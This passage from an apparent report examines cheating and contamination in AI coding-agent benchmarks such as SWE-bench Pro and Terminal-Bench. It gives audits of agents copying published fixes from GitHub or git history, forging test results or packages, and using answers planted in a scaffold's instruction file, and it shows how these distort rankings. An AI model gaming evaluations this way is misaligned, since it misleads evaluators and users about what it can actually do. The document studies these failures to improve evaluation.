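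Other results show little or no cheating. Shao and colleagues found no problem affecting the score in five of the trace sets they audited, which contained 820 traces in total. Four of the five came from internal test suites, where an agent is probably less likely to find solutions online. When the V2 team left the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. By contrast, Opus 4.8 found the fix online in 57% of traces in Cursor's audit, although the tasks and set-up differed. So the premise holds for some models on some benchmarks, but nobody can assume it holds for a particular score without looking at the runs.

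The evidence for the two premises also mostly concerns different flaws. The Berkeley exploit for SWE-bench Verified forges test results, whereas models in real runs mostly look up published fixes. The V2 team did catch agents forging software packages, but only in a few tasks. A model that copies fixes may never forge a test result, and may still be able to copy them when the harness prevents forgery. The Berkeley result is therefore poor evidence for the premise about what ranked models do, but trace audits support that premise without it.

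### What blocking the answers did to SWE-bench Pro scores

While repairing SWE-bench Pro, the V2 team found that a frontier model had copied the published fix word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those passes held up. The change in score from the 114 lost passes is:

(351 − 237) / 731 = 0.156

The model's score would therefore fall by 15.6 percentage points if none of its other results changed.

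Some results probably changed by chance, since agents often pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. All 351 tasks were passes to begin with, so chance could only lower the number of passes, and some of the 114 might have failed in a second run even with GitHub open. A control run with GitHub open would show how many, but *SWE-Bench Pro V2* doesn't report one.

*SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, the separate repair of the same benchmark, offers a better comparison because it counted changes in both directions. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Chance alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, because an agent with probability p of passing a task has the same probability, p(1 − p), of passing then failing as of failing then passing. The imbalance of 186 to 15 is far too large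 to be chance, and the difference of 171 is a rough estimate of how many passes depended on the leaks.

The V2 paper doesn't name the model or give the number of tasks for this comparison. If the model attempted all 731 tasks, a net loss of 171 would be 23.4 percentage points. Some of those runs may have been honest but needed a blocked site for another reason, such as downloading a software package.

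These estimates are similar to the drops Jain measured in Cursor's sealed rerun, which were 14.1 points for Opus 4.8 and 20.7 for Composer 2.5. Exploitation has clearly raised some models' SWE-bench Pro scores by a lot, but not every model's, since the older Opus 4.6 dropped less than one point in the same rerun.

### Copying a fix without needing it

The model that copied 351 fixes passed about two-thirds of those tasks without access to GitHub. On V2, with the web and the git history blocked, Opus 5 fails only four of the 642 tasks.

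GPT-5.6 Sol is a more direct example. Luo and colleagues compared it with other OpenAI models on a set of SWE-bench Pro tasks and found that it committed violations on 68% of them. Most violations by OpenAI models came from the git history. V2 closes that route, and GPT-5.6 Sol still passes 95.5% of tasks. V2's repairs also made the benchmark easier in some ways, and the model ran in a different scaffold. Even so, it probably didn't need to look up most of the fixes it copied. A high violation rate is therefore poor evidence of what an agent could do without the shortcut, although it is good evidence of how the agent got its passes.

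Opus 5's 99.4% shows that it can produce working patches for these bugs without looking them up. It doesn't show how many it could repair if the bugs were new, because memory could still explain some of the V2 passes.

### How each threat distorts a ranking

Inflated scores change a ranking only if some models gain more than others. On Frontier Science, the set of research-level science problems, Shao and colleagues judged 65.0% of GPT-5.5's passing runs and 69.7% of Kimi K2.6's to be misleading, a difference that chance could explain. Those scores are weak evidence of how well either model reasons about science, but they could still rank the two correctly.

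In Jain's rerun of SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, some models gained more than others. The rerun compares 18 combinations of model and effort setting (how much the model works on a problem), and the table shows eight of them.

| Model and effort setting | Open score | Sealed score | Open rank | Sealed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1 | 1 |
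| Opus 4.8, extra high | 88.9% | 80.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 84.8% | 80.5% | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.8, low | 79.5% | 74.4% | 8 | 14 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.0% | 75.2% | 10 | 11 |
| Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 75.3% | 74.2% | 18 | 15 |

The top three keep their places, so someone who wanted only the best model would choose the same one from either ranking. The middle of the table changes a lot, partly because ninth and eighteenth place were less than four points apart. Across all 18 combinations, the rank correlation between the open and sealed orders is about 0.76, where 1 would mean identical orders. Repairing Terminal-Bench's defective tasks changed the ranking much less, with a correlation of 0.958 across 19 agents, according to Buchanan and colleagues.

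Even when scores rank models in the right order, the gaps between them can mislead. Opus 4.8 at maximum effort led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the open runs but by only 6.0 in the sealed runs, so the open scores made the improvement look nearly two and a half times as large.

How much a model gains from exploitation also depends on how the evaluator runs it. Sealing the sandbox lowered Opus 4.8's score by 3.8 points at high effort and by 9.1 points at maximum effort. Jain notes that models tried to cheat more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

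The scaffold also matters. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that scaffolds built around a command line let agents search the git history and the network unless the evaluator blocks both. But a higher score in one scaffold doesn't by itself indicate cheating. GPT models did better in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, a plain command-line scaffold, by margins from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5. Under V2's locked protocol, two of three open models varied by less than two points across three scaffolds, though their scores were close to 100%, which left little room for differences. The third model, Inkling, varied by 7.5 points.

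A submitter can also distort a ranking by supplying answers to the agent. In March 2026, ForgeCode's agent led the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard with 81.8%. Stein and colleagues found that on two tasks, the scaffold's instruction file clearly contained the exact answer needed to pass. For one of these tasks, the file contained a note that an earlier run had failed by naming the wrong AI model, along with the right name. The agent copied that name into its answer, then checked it by searching the same file.

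Stein and colleagues replaced the result of every run that referred to the instruction file with the result from the next-best submission that used the same model. ForgeCode's score fell to 71.7%, which would have put it 14th. That estimate may be too low, because an agent can refer to an instruction file that contains no answers. Counting only the two clear cases as failures would have lowered the score by at most 2.2 points on an 89-task benchmark.

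How much contamination helps a model depends on what it trained on and when. A newer model may have trained on more of the published fixes, so some of its lead over an older one may come from memory. The measured effect on rankings has been modest. When Wu and colleagues removed suspect tasks from SWE-bench Verified results, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5, Claude 4 and Doubao-Seed stayed in the same order, though Doubao-Seed's lead over GPT-5 grew from 7.0 to 10.3 points. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks that remain depend on each model's training cutoff.

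An evaluator can remove much of exploitation's effect on a ranking by running every model in the same sealed set-up. But if the benchmark uses old public bugs, a model can still rank higher because it has memorised more of them.

### What to look for in a published score

A useful score comes with a full description of what ran. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports results for a "system", meaning a model, an effort setting and a scaffold together. The scaffold's version matters too. The SWE-bench team warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of its minimal scaffold aren't necessarily comparable, because the two versions pass the model's commands to the computer differently.

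The next thing to check is what the agent could access. NIST reports that CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify either set-up, so CAISI discovered the difference only by reading the other evaluators' posted transcripts. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, and in hacking tests it lets agents install software and visit approved sites. Anyone publishing a score should state whether the agent had a network connection, whether the git history contained the fix, and whether grading took place in a fresh copy of the environment.

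Readers should also look for an audit of the passing runs. Luo and colleagues suggest publishing an "integrity gap" beside each score, the share of passes that were unearned. Counting only confirmed violations, 73% of Claude Fable 5's passes and 11% of Fable 5.1's were affected on the SWE-bench Pro tasks they compared, which a pass rate alone wouldn't show. The gap is only as reliable as the audit behind it, so NIST recommends that evaluators describe how they reviewed the transcripts even if they can't release them.

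If the fixes became public before the model's training data ended, contamination may have affected the score, and the evaluator should offer other evidence, such as results on newer tasks.

The number of attempts matters because developers can choose which result to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes on their answers, let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points on the site's scale. The same kind of selection can inflate agent benchmark scores. If identical runs of an agent vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the agent's true mean.

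Small leads deserve little weight in any case. On a Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard from summer 2026, the top two entries scored 83.8% and 83.1%, each with a margin of error of more than one point. On V2, Opus 5 scored 99.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The V2 team writes that small differences among the strongest systems "are not capability differences". These error ranges account only for chance, not for one agent having found more answers online than another.

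How far a high score supports a claim about skill depends on which of these precautions the evaluator took:

| How the evaluator ran the test | What a high score supports |
|---|---|
| Old public bugs, open network, no audit of passes | The agent can get passes in this set-up, by some means |
| Old public bugs, sealed sandbox, separate grading | The agent can produce patches that pass for these bugs, through skill or memory |
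| Bugs fixed after the model's training ended, sealed sandbox, separate grading | The agent can fix new bugs in similar public projects |
| Private code the model never saw, sealed sandbox, separate grading | The agent can fix bugs in unfamiliar code of that kind |

Each row assumes that the tests are sound. A company choosing an agent for its private code needs evidence like that in the last row. It could produce some by trying the agent on a few dozen of its past bugs, with the fixes removed from the version history.

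### What leaderboards require of submitters

Leaderboards used to require little explanation from submitters. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) had to supplement the entries with academic papers, blog posts and LinkedIn posts to establish who had submitted what. However, SWE-bench did keep logs and traces of submissions, and NIST notes that these let people measure the effect of the git-history loophole after its discovery.

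After finding several cases of cheating, the Terminal-Bench team announced stricter rules for version 2.0. Submitters must provide a trace for every passing run, and an AI judge reads every trace. A run that exploits a loophole scores zero. If the submitter altered the benchmark or gave the agent information about particular tasks, the whole submission is removed. Submitters can challenge the judge's findings, and the team promised to publish the judge so that submitters can check their runs beforehand.

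Version 2.1 takes submissions through Harbor, a platform for running agent benchmarks. According to Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard*, each entry needs at least five attempts per task, the correct version of every task, and standard limits on time and computing resources. Harbor checks these requirements automatically, then uses a language model to analyse the traces. Administrators review the entry before publishing it, and the runs become public so that reviewers can inspect them. Submitters generally can't edit or delete a run once it is part of an entry.

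These rules would have exposed some of the earlier cheating, such as OB-1's changed time limits, but they leave gaps. Terminal-Bench lets agents use the internet, so the judge has to catch lookups that a sealed sandbox would prevent. Five attempts per task reduce the effect of luck, but a submitter could run the whole benchmark several times and upload the best set. Harbor also lets submitters rerun failed tasks and attach the new results, but it doesn't explain how the extra attempts count towards the score.

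The rules do even less about contamination. The form that accompanies an entry has fields for the agent's name and web page, the organisation behind it, and the name and provider of each model. It has no field for when each model's training data ended or whether the developer checked that data for the benchmark's tasks.
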